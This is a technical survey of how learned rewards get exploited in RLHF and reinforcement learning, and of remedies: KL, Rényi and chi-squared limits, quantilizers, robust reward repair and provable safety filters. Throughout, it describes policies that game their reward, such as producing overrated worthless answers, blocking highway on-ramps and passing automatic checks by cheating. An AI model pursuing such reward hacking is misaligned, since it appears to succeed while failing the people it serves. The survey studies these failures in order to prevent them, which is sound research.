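*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when the errors have no upper limit. The learned reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0, so extreme values are not very rare. Otherwise it is light-tailed.

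Their first theorem says that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an average reward above any chosen number and a KL divergence below any chosen positive number. The proof works as follows:

1. Take all answers with a reward above a high threshold t, and call their combined probability under the reference policy p.
2. Raise their combined probability to c/t. They now add at least about c to the average reward.
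3. The divergence is at most about (c/t) ln(1/p). For a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises, while the gain does not.

For example, let c = 10. With the heavy tail p = 1/t³, the divergence is about 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. With the light tail p = e^(−t), it stays close to 10 nats however high the threshold is.

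A second theorem shows that if a quantity is light-tailed, a small divergence permits only a small change in its average. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true utility light-tailed, a policy very close to the reference policy can therefore have an enormous learned reward with no real improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The name somewhat overstates the result, because true utility stays near that of the reference policy. Training is then wasted but need not do damage, unless one of the rare new answers is extremely harmful.

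The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence will grow without limit during training, which may still produce real improvement. They are more pessimistic about capping the divergence or adjusting β to hold it at a target. Once the divergence reaches the cap or target, the policy can raise its reward further only by making its false answers more extreme. It can offset the added divergence by giving those answers less often or by giving up quality elsewhere, and they expect it to give up quality. This argument relies on a simplified model and is not a proof.

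Weakening the penalty provably helps if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. The true utility of the best penalised policy then grows without limit as β approaches zero. Under slightly stronger conditions, the same contrast appears if the optimiser picks at random among answers with a reward above a threshold. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed error leaves the average true utility at its original level, while light-tailed error lets it rise indefinitely.

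The positive results require the error to be independent of V, and Kwa and colleagues say that this seems not to hold in practice. They give an example where V is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with V between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with a variance of 4, and all other answers have no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality and its tail is light. Yet nearly all the answers with extreme rewards are mediocre ones with large errors, because a large error is more common than a large V. As the reward threshold rises, the average true utility of the answers above it goes to zero.

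To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama 7B chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so even a weak KL penalty would outweigh the gain.

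This is reassuring about abnormal strings in two fairly small models, though the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. It is weaker evidence about exploits that read like normal text. Other researchers had already found that real quality falls when a policy is trained too long against a small reward model. The positive theorem would rule this out if its assumptions held. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and utility explains the difference.

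### Limits that grow faster than KL

The weakness in the example is that KL counts a huge increase in one answer's probability only logarithmically. Other measures of distance react more strongly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures with an adjustable order a:

D_a(π ‖ π₀) = (1/(a − 1)) ln E[(π/π₀)^a]

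with the average taken over the reference policy's answers. As a approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At a = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over the same answers. As a goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio for any answer.

The table applies a limit of 0.1 nats to each measure in the example. Each of the last two columns assumes that the policy uses the full 0.1 nats in one way.

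| Limit of 0.1 nats on | Highest rate of the worthless answer | False reward gained | Real quality gained, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1.2% | 11.9 | 0.45 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.032% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Largest probability ratio | 0.00011% | 0.0001 | 0.19 |

Changing the measure reduces the false gain by a factor of about 37 in the second row and 110,000 in the third. The possible real gain falls by much less. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, the reward stays finite under a limit on the Rényi divergence of order above 1 but not under a limit on KL. The class includes tails such as e^(−√x) but not power laws such as 1/x³.

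If the error has finite variance under the reference policy π₀, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from π₀ to π can raise the average error by at most σ√χ², where σ is the error's standard deviation under π₀ and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from π₀. In the example, σ is 1 and giving the worthless answer 1% of the time makes √χ² equal to 10, so the bound is 10, which is exactly the false gain.

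Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a method on this kind of bound. They assume that the learned reward and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two can differ by any amount. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) (learned gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²))

where each gain is relative to the reference policy and in units of that reward's standard deviation. The corresponding penalty is λ√χ², with λ equal to the learned reward's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²).

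If real quality in the example varies by one point and is unrelated to the error, λ is 1. The penalty then cancels the gain from the worthless answer at every rate, whether both are 10 or both are 1,000. This weight is strict, because a small shift towards really better answers also gains no more than the penalty subtracts. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the policy is better than the reference policy if the right-hand side is above zero, but they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that an improvement is possible.

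Laidlaw and colleagues also penalise differences in occupancy measure, whereas the usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state. Over many steps, small changes in action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties based on action probabilities can give a similar guarantee in general. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two comparisons are the same.

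They tested both changes in five settings where unrestricted training exploits the learned or hand-written reward. In the traffic simulation, the reward is average speed, and the trained cars raise it by blocking the on-ramps to keep highway traffic flowing freely. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method.

| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Watering tomatoes |
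|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | Same as for actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as for actions | 9.17 |
| *Reference policy, for comparison* | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |

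Every penalty in the table prevented the worst exploitation. Switching from penalties on actions to penalties on occupancy measures mattered most, especially for glucose, where penalties on actions did not improve on the reference policy. Switching from KL to chi-squared mattered less. For the language model, the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between training runs with KL. A version that compared only the states visited gave mixed results. With chi-squared it barely improved on the reference policy in traffic, while with KL it had the best result on the pandemic task, −10.24.

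Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty weight by the true reward it produced, which a designer wouldn't know. Occupancy measures are also harder to compare than action probabilities, because the method must train a second neural network to estimate how much more often the policy visits each state and action than the reference policy does.

### Capping the probability ratio

The strictest limit in this family caps how much more likely any answer can become. Jessica Taylor proposed an agent with this property, called a *quantilizer*. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions of a base distribution by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) announcement of the work, motivates the idea with the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

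No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer and c(a) any harm that the estimate leaves out, where c(a) is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. This bound holds however large the errors in the estimate are, and the designer doesn't have to describe the harm.

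In the running example, a 0.1-quantilizer gives the worthless answer at most once in 100,000 times. If the estimate is otherwise accurate and quality is normally distributed, the quantilizer raises average quality by about 1.75 standard deviations. Its KL divergence is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A KL cap of that size would allow the worthless answer 20% of the time, so the kind of limit matters far more here than its size in nats.

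A simple way to get a similar cap is to draw n answers from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest reward. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, so it is at most n times as likely as under the reference policy.

The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If the reference policy causes a disaster once in 1,000 times, a guarantee that allows a tenfold increase still permits one in 100. The blog post *when to use quantilization* defends this reliance by arguing that teachers may forget some failures when they specify a reward, but should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves.

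The cap also has to apply to whole answers or plans. If an agent quantilizes ten successive decisions separately at q = 0.1, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of 10¹⁰. A quantilizer also can't find anything much better than the best of what the base distribution offers, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to exceed it.

### What can be said for the KL penalty

A KL penalty and a KL cap differ less than the general discussion of constraints suggests. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty, with a suitable weight, is the Lagrangian form of the cap. Each weight β has exactly one best policy, so the ties that can make a fixed weight fail don't arise. In the running example, β ≈ 106 gives the same policy as the cap of 0.1 nats. The designer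 can find that weight by adjusting β during training until the divergence reaches 0.1 nats.

There is also evidence that the penalty makes training more stable. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise posts. They compared the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness without reference to another policy. At a learning rate where KL training works well, all three sizes quickly overoptimised with the entropy bonus. The middle size (2.8 billion parameters) did so even at learning rates 10 and 20 times lower.

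Çağatan and Akgün explain that a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference policy and pulls it back, while an entropy bonus rewards improbable text and so doesn't pull it back. The evidence is limited to one task and one training run per setting, with another language model as the judge. It also doesn't show that a penalty is always necessary, because at the lower learning rate the smallest model improved about as much with the entropy bonus set to zero.

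The pull towards the reference policy can also do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training in which an automatic check accepts or rejects each answer, and some accepted answers are cheats. All accepted answers receive the same reward, so the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty raises their probabilities by the same factor, and the proportion of cheats among them stays as it was in the reference policy. In one experiment, training with a weak penalty reduced the proportion of cheats below that level. Raising β to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

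Another option is to move the reference policy during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds that periodically resetting it to the current policy works better than using a lower fixed β or a gradually decreasing one. In theory, i rounds of training with resets lead to the same policy as a single weight of β/i, so the advantage must come from the path training takes to that policy. Because each round lowers the effective weight in this way, resets don't permanently stop the policy from exploiting a large error. In the running example at β = 200, the policy gives the worthless answer 0.015% of the time after one round, 2.2% after two and 77% after three.

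Some recent training omits the KL term. Wang and colleagues cite two examples from 2025. Hu and colleagues improved reasoning without a KL term, and Yu and colleagues argue that there is no need to suppress a large divergence if it supports better reasoning. Hu and colleagues used rewards from fixed rules, which give a policy fewer errors to exploit than a learned reward model does, so their success is only weak evidence that training on human preferences can do without a penalty.

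In Wang and colleagues' tests with a learned reward model, quality peaked at a divergence of 27 to 45 nats, depending on the method. Even 27 nats is enough to make an answer certain when its original probability was one in 500 billion. Limiting the divergence to that level therefore gives little protection against a particular rare error, and a much tighter limit would have excluded the policies that did best.

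### Stopping at a target reward

A constraint can also limit the learned reward itself. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed this in 2023, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version for reward models that are language models. Engineers first train without a KL penalty and record the learned reward at which true quality peaks, as measured by a better evaluator. They then train again, keeping the policy close to the reference policy while bringing the learned reward to that value. Lagrange multipliers, limited to between −1 and 1, enforce the target. A negative multiplier turns the reward into a penalty, so the policy no longer gains by exceeding the target.

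In the running example, a target of 1 would remove any incentive to give the worthless answer more than about 0.1% of the time. But the policy can reach the same average reward through better answers or through the worthless one. Reaching the target through the worthless answer requires a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats, while raising real quality by a full point requires 0.5. Finding the target also requires an evaluator that can detect when quality starts to fall, and the target may be out of date once the policy or the prompts change.

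A constraint can also limit a separate learned measure of harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) enforces such a limit with a fixed penalty that applies only to violations, because the usual guarantees for multiplier methods rely on averaging, which isn't possible with a large model's parameters. It proves that any violation by the best policy stays below a small bound. That policy therefore can't exceed the harm limit by much to gain helpfulness, but the method doesn't protect against errors in the harm score.

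### Repairing the reward

Wang and colleagues object to KL control in general because it limits how far a policy can pursue a wrong objective but does not correct the objective. They prefer to change the reward. One way is to train the reward model to be cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to fit human comparisons and also to give low scores to answers selected for their high scores, which directly targets the selection effect.

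If several reward models are available, their disagreement can lower the reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a formula for use with the KL objective, whose cautious version replaces the reward with

−β ln E[e^(−r/β)]

where the average is over the plausible rewards. Suppose one of five models gives the worthless answer 1,000 and the others give it 0. Their plain average is 200, but at β = 1 this formula gives 0.22. If all five share the error, it gives 1,000, so it fails in the same way as the disagreement penalties for dynamics models.

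Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend the approach of Laidlaw and colleagues. They train the policy against the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the learned one. With ρ as that correlation, g as the learned gain in standard deviations and the true reward scaled to a standard deviation of one, they prove that

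true gain ≥ ρg − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − g²)

The resulting policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and language-model settings, and their true rewards were competitive. The better worst-case returns are unsurprising, because the method optimises for them. The designer also has to choose the correlation, and the values that worked best ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. Policies trained with the original method sometimes visited states that the reference policy never visited, because the method's second neural network had too little training to detect them. Training that network more thoroughly greatly reduced such visits.

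Wang and colleagues argue that planning for the worst reward is too cautious. Their method minimises *regret*, which is how much less reward the policy earns than the best policy for whichever reward turns out to be true. For each prompt, they let the true rewards differ from the learned ones by up to δ in total. If three answers have learned rewards of 10, 9 and 5 and δ is 4, the regret-minimising policy gives the first answer 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5%. A policy that maximises its worst-case reward gives each of those two answers half the time.

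They tested this on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and measured quality with a reward model that was not used in training. The table shows the largest improvement at any point in training, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak improvement in quality | KL divergence at the peak, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Regret minimisation, δ rising with KL divergence | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO, a standard training method | 1.27 | 39 |
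| PPO, an older standard method | 1.20 | 27 |
| Several reward models, with a penalty on disagreement | 1.00 | 36 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33 |

Two of the methods designed to prevent exploitation did worse than ordinary training, which supports the complaint about excessive caution. However, none of the training runs included a KL penalty, so the comparison can't show that repairing the reward is better than using one. The comparison also reports peaks, which can't be found without the separate reward model.

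Wang and colleagues prove that regret minimisation does at least as well as the worst-case approach if the learned reward ranks all answers correctly. But exploitation usually means that the learned reward ranks a bad answer above a good one, which violates this condition. In the running example with δ = 4, regret minimisation gives the worthless answer every time, because that answer's lead of 1,000 points is far larger than the error the method allows for.

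## What does projecting actions onto a safe set guarantee?

A safety filter's guarantee depends on how the designer chooses the allowed set. The filter doesn't use the reward, so the designer doesn't have to allow for errors in it. Repairing the reward, by contrast, works only if the designer has allowed for a large enough error.

### Why checking the next step is not enough

Suppose the electric car is driving at 20 m/s towards a barrier 60 metres away. Once a second, its policy selects an acceleration between −5 and +5 m/s². A simple filter blocks any action that would make the car hit the barrier within the next second. The policy is rewarded for speed, so it outputs +5 m/s². The car would travel only 22.5 metres in that second, so the filter allows the action.

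The car is now 37.5 metres from the barrier and moving at 25 m/s. With full braking, it needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v, which is 62.5 metres at this speed. Even if it brakes fully from here on, it will hit the barrier at about 16 m/s.

The filter should instead keep the car where its distance from the barrier is at least v²/10. A car in this set of states can always stay in it, because full braking reduces the distance to the barrier and the stopping distance by the same amount. Such a set is *controlled invariant*, which means that every state in it has at least one available action that keeps the system in it. For the next second, the filter has to check that

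60 − 20 − a/2 ≥ (20 + a)²/10

where a is the acceleration. Within the car's range, this holds whenever a is zero or negative, so the filter changes +5 to 0. One second later the car is 40 metres away, and the only allowed action is −5. It stops four seconds later, just as it reaches the barrier.

Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, solve the same problem for the joints of a robot arm. An acceleration that breaks no limit during the next interval can still make a later violation unavoidable, so they calculate a range of accelerations that leaves at least one valid choice at every future decision.

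For most systems, no one can describe a controlled invariant set with a formula as simple as v²/10. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) starts from a backup policy instead. It counts a state as safe if the backup policy would take the system from there to a small region proven safe, within a fixed time and without breaking a limit on the way. For the car, the backup policy could be full braking, and the region could be the states in which the car is stationary.

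A better backup policy makes the safe set larger. If the car's backup policy braked at only 2.5 m/s², it would need 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so the car at 60 metres would be outside the set even though it can brake hard enough to stop in time. Yun and colleagues train their backup policy by reinforcement learning. The guarantee doesn't depend on how well that training goes, because the filter simulates the backup policy and includes in the set only the states from which that policy works.

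### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts provably safe methods into masking, projection and *action replacement*, which swaps an unsafe action for a fixed emergency action or a random safe one. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a mask removes the first, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

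Masking is harder when actions are continuous, because there is no list from which to remove options. Kiemel and Kröger let the policy output a number m between −1 and 1 and map it onto the safe range:

a = a_min + (a_max − a_min)(1 + m)/2

For the car at 60 metres, the safe range is −5 to 0 m/s², so m = 1 means coasting and m = 0 means braking at 2.5 m/s². *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (Tabas and Zhang, 2021) extends the idea to several actions at once. If the policy's output lies 60% of the way from the centre of a box to its edge, the paper's formula picks the action that lies 60% of the way to the edge of the safe set in the same direction.

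Projection requires solving a small optimisation problem at each step, which is to minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over the safe actions u, where u₀ is the proposal. If the limits are linear in the action, this is a *quadratic programme*, which computers can solve quickly. With a single limit a·u ≥ b, there is even a formula. If u₀ breaks the limit, the projected action is

u = u₀ + a(b − a·u₀)/‖a‖²

Suppose a robot's proposed action is to move right at 3 m/s and forwards at 1 m/s, but its rightward speed is limited to 1 m/s. Then a = (−1, 0) and b = −1, and the formula reduces the rightward speed to 1 m/s and leaves the forward speed unchanged.

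### Barrier functions and shields

A *control barrier function* h measures how much room is left. It is zero or positive at every safe state and negative elsewhere. In the discrete-time form that Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, describe, the filter requires

h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ ρh(sₜ)

with ρ between 0 and 1. Applying the condition repeatedly gives h(sₜ) ≥ ρᵗh(s₀), so a system that starts with room to spare never runs out of it. For h to qualify, every safe state must have an available action that meets the condition.

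In the braking example, the distance to the barrier minus v²/10 qualifies as a barrier function, but the distance alone does not because the brakes are too weak. This margin starts at 20 metres, and ρ determines how quickly the car may use it up. At ρ = 0 the car may coast, at ρ = 0.5 it must brake at 2.3 m/s² or more, and at ρ = 1 it must immediately brake fully.

The discrete condition is often nonlinear in the action, so many filters use a continuous-time version, which requires that h decrease at a rate of at most αh for some constant α. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, this condition is a linear constraint on the action, and the projection becomes a small quadratic programme. But real controllers act in steps, so h can fall slightly below zero between corrections. Yang and colleagues prove that, for a simple system whose velocity is the action, the possible shortfall shrinks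 to zero as the steps become shorter.

A *shield* enforces a rule written in formal logic, which can cover sequences of events as well as single states. For example, a rule might require that a car never enter a junction on red and always leave a junction within ten seconds. Krasowski and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Alshiekh and colleagues that converts such a rule into an automaton and checks it against a finite model of the environment. The policy ranks its actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. The time to construct the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method suits only small problems.

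### Policies whose form enforces the limit

In *POLICEd RL*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) place a buffer in front of the forbidden region and force the policy network to be an affine function of the state there (a linear function plus a constant). They use no filter after training. If the dynamics are also affine, then so is the speed towards the forbidden region, which is therefore highest at a corner of the buffer. If the system moves away from the forbidden region at every corner, it does so everywhere in the buffer and cannot cross it.

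Real dynamics are rarely affine. If they differ from an affine approximation by at most ε, Bouvier and colleagues require the policy to move the system away at a speed of at least 2ε at each corner. One ε covers the difference at the corner and the other covers the difference inside the buffer. The buffer must also be wide enough that the system can't jump over it in one step. In their simplest example, a point moves at most 0.1 units per step, so the buffer is 0.1 units wide.

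The method doesn't require equations for the dynamics, but it covers only one affine limit, and the action must affect the limited quantity directly. A car's acceleration affects its speed directly but its position only through its speed, so the method can guarantee that the car stays within a speed limit but not that it stops before the barrier. The number of corners of a box also doubles with each dimension, reaching 1,024 in ten dimensions.

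ATACOM changes the action space instead, as its developers explain in Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021). The states that exactly satisfy the constraints form a surface, and the policy can choose only movements tangent to that surface. A limit such as "at most 5" can be handled the same way, because adding a variable for the unused room turns it into an equation.

A finite step along the tangent to a curved surface ends slightly off the surface. On a circle of radius 1, a tangent step of length 0.1 ends 0.5% outside. A correction term pulls the system back, so violations are small but not zero. The developers also say that the method can't rule out long-term traps. In their example, an animal avoids every predator in a pack at each step but still ends up surrounded.

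### What exactly is guaranteed

Let S be the safe set, and let K(s) be the set of actions that lead from state s only to states in S. If the agent starts in S, K(s) is nonempty for every s in S, and the filter executes only actions from K(s), then the agent always stays in S. This follows by induction, since each step ends in a state in S, where another allowed action exists.

This argument doesn't depend on the reward. If a programming error multiplied the reward for speed by a million, the filter would still change the car's acceleration from +5 to 0, but a fixed penalty for hitting the barrier might no longer deter the policy. For the same reason, Yun and colleagues can prove that their filter makes any policy safe, even one whose training failed. When they removed the filter from a trained drone policy, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 0%. When they added it to a policy trained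 without it, every episode was safe, although the policy performed worse.

An error in the dynamics model can break the guarantee. On a wet road, the car might brake at only 4 m/s². The car that coasted to 40 metres would then hit the barrier at about 9 m/s, even though every action passed the filter. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a model that covers every outcome that can occur, though it may also include outcomes that can't. A designer who assumes braking at 4 m/s² will keep the car safe on both roads but make it brake earlier than necessary on the dry one. If disturbances can be arbitrarily large, a hard guarantee is generally impossible.

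The methods differ in the knowledge they need and in the limits of what they guarantee:

| Method | Knowledge needed | Main limit of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, replacement or projection | A test for safe actions, based on a model that covers all real outcomes | Holds only if a safe action is always available |
| Barrier function | A valid h, and dynamics that are linear in the action for a fast solution | Small violations are possible between time steps |
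| Shield | A formal rule and a finite model of the environment | Practical only for small problems |
| Backup policy | The full dynamics and a small region of proven safety | Covers only states from which the backup policy succeeds |
| POLICEd RL | Sampled transitions and an upper bound on ε | Holds only once training has met the condition at every corner |
| ATACOM | Formulas for the constraints and a way to control the robot's movements precisely | Small violations, and no protection against long-term traps |

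POLICEd RL requires some knowledge of the dynamics, in the form of a bound on ε, even though it may appear not to need a model. Bouvier and colleagues estimate this bound from samples and acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low.

### What can still go wrong inside the set

An action filter lets through every mistake that doesn't break one of its limits, as the hard rule did with plan D in the earlier table of routes. It restricts the policy's actions without improving its aims, so if a learned reward mistakenly favours stopping beside a certain billboard, the filter will let the car park there all day, because a stationary car is safe.

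Optimisation also tends to push the agent to the edge of the safe set. If the reward gives too much weight to speed, the filtered car will brake as late as the filter allows, and even a small error in the assumed braking power can cause a collision. In Kiemel and Kröger's tests, the trained policy used the full permitted range of joint positions and speeds, right up to the limits.

A filter can also stop the agent from finishing its task. Suppose a robot heads straight for a goal behind a round pillar. When it reaches the pillar, its whole movement points into the pillar, so the projection removes all of it. The robot stays safe but never reaches the goal. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, note that filters can create such resting points, or make the system circle endlessly, even if the original controller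 always reached its goal. They reduce the problem by tuning the controller and filter together, but only for linear systems. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, list deadlock among the open problems of barrier filters, along with states where no action satisfies the constraint.

The filter protects only the limits its designer includes. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses learned dynamics, the filtered policy broke none of its protected limits on six control tasks, but it exceeded limits on speed, angle and rate of change that the filter left out. Policies trained with a penalty for every limit reached zero violations. A penalty is often easier to apply to a long list of limits, because the designer only has to detect a violation, not work out how to prevent it.

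Designers sometimes deliberately narrow what counts as unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues explain that many systems guarantee only "legal" safety, under which unavoidable collisions caused by others are not violations.

### Early comparisons with penalties

Kiemel and Kröger trained a simulated seven-joint arm to move as fast as possible. They compared their safe range of accelerations with two penalties and tested each policy in 1,000 episodes. The best possible average speed was about 0.92.

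| Method | Average speed, 240 decisions per second | Episodes with a violation | Average speed, 20 decisions per second | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe range of accelerations | 0.91 | 0.0% | 0.88 | 0.0% |
| Reward falls gradually above half the limit | 0.51 | 8.0% | 0.44 | 1.2% |
| Reward is zero during a violation | 0.71 | 52.7% | 0.58 | 41.5% |

The gradual penalty slowed the arm because it discouraged high speeds that were safe. The other penalty was weak because a violation removed only the reward for the steps during which it lasted. The results therefore show that these two penalties worked poorly, but a larger penalty that started at the limit might have worked better.

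Tabas and Zhang controlled batteries and other power sources in a simulated electricity grid with three generators. The generators' angles had to stay within 0.1 radians of their normal values. A policy trained with a penalty for exceeding this limit did so early in training, later learned to stay within it, and then exceeded it again in a test with new disturbances. The policy restricted to safe actions stayed within the limit throughout. Tabas and Zhang tuned the penalty weight by hand and show only example runs, so the comparison shows that a penalty can fail on new disturbances, but not how often. Their guarantee relies on known bounds on the disturbances, and these bounds must also cover errors in their linear model.

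Bouvier and colleagues tested POLICEd RL on another simulated arm with seven joints, which had to reach a target without entering a forbidden region. The table gives results over 500 episodes. TD3 is a standard training method, CPO limits expected cost, and PPO-Barrier learns its own barrier function.

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Target reached without a violation | Average reward |
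|---|---|---|---|
| POLICEd RL with a penalty | 100% | 93.4% | −16.2 |
| POLICEd RL without a penalty | 41.6% | 41.6% | −70.1 |
| TD3 with a penalty | 28.4% | 12.0% | −45.2 |
| TD3 without a penalty | 53.4% | 48.8% | −45.7 |
| CPO | 89.9% | 2.0% | −96.7 |
| PPO-Barrier | 86.2% | 86.2% | −41.3 |

Despite the special form of its policy, POLICEd RL violated the constraint in most episodes when trained without a penalty, because nothing taught the policy to move away from the forbidden region at the corners of the buffer. The guarantee holds only once a check confirms that the policy does so. Oddly, the penalty made violations more common with TD3, which suggests that this baseline was badly tuned or had not finished learning. The comparison therefore supports POLICEd RL more strongly than it counts against penalties in general.

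### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compared a safety filter with CPO and ordinary training on two simulated navigation tasks. With a valid filter, the agent had no violations, and its return was at least as high as with CPO or ordinary training. An approximate filter greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

Yun and colleagues ran a broader comparison on two tasks. In one, a vehicle had to follow a winding path that swung 2.5 metres to each side, although it could safely go only 1.8 metres from the centre. In the other, a drone had to fly a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above the permitted height. They trained each method ten times and tested the result of each run in 1,000 episodes. The errors in the table are distances from the desired path, in metres.

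| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 | 47.3% | 1.00 |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 | 99.9% | 1.14 |
| Adjusted multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 | 58.6% | 1.94 |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 | 70.0% | 10.62 |
| Barrier filter | 100% | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 |
| Backup policy designed by hand | 100% | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 |
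| Learned backup policy | 100% | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 |

Only the learned backup policy combined complete safety with accurate flying. But the high penalty was nearly as safe, with a worst violation of 4 millimetres on the drone, and it followed the loop more accurately than the barrier filter and the hand-designed backup policy. A hard method with a small safe set can therefore perform worse than a well-chosen penalty.

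The size of the safe set explains much of the difference between the two backup policies. The hand-designed policy could recover in 35.5% of cases from relevant states close to the height limit, and the learned policy in 69.3%. All the guarantees in this comparison rely on exact knowledge of the dynamics, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filters would work with a wrong model.

### Using a filter and a penalty together

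When a filter alone prevents a crash, the reward may not discourage the policy from proposing the action that would have caused it. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection with five learning algorithms on simulated pendulum and drone tasks. All three methods kept the system safe, replacement performed best on average, and a penalty for triggering the filter improved performance further.

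The penalty weight still has to suit the task. In a drone experiment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), a filter without a penalty intervened 170 times on average, with an average return of −177. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.5 reduced the interventions to about 0.5 and raised the return to −25. With a weight of 2, the filter intervened 39 times and the return was −156. A badly chosen weight can therefore reduce performance, but a valid filter still keeps the system safe.

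Yang and colleagues use both remedies in training so that the robot can work without a filter afterwards. Their penalty depends on how much the proposed action violates the barrier condition and how far it is from the filter's corrected action. They tested the approach in 1,000 simulated rooms, where an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table shows how often it succeeded.

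| Training | With a filter at run time | Without a filter at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

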